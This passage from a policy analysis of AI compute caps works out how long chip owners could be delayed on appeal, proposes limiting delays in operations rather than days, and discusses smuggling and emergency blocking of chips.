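With 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip and a cap of 10²⁶ operations on each training run, some possible delays compare as follows:

| Chips | Delay | Share of the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 2 days | 0.03% |
| 29,000 | 7 days | 7% |
| 10,000 | 60 days | 21% |
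| 29,000 | 100 days | 100% |

A two-day delay for 400 GPUs is therefore a small concession, but a 60-day delay for 10,000 is not if the missing patch would let the owner evade the cap. An overseer could set the limit in operations instead of days. A limit of 1% of the cap would give 400 GPUs 72 days and 10,000 GPUs about three. The overseer would also have to add up each owner's delays over the year, because otherwise an owner could file one appeal after another.

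The reply is weaker for smuggling, because smugglers can truck chips away in an afternoon. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers brought over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. When a chip appears to be in the wrong place, inspectors should arrive before the owner is notified, and the owner can appeal afterwards. Counting operations also doesn't help if the danger is a finished model that could do serious harm within hours. In that case the overseer would have to block the chips first and accept that this will sometimes stop an honest owner's work.
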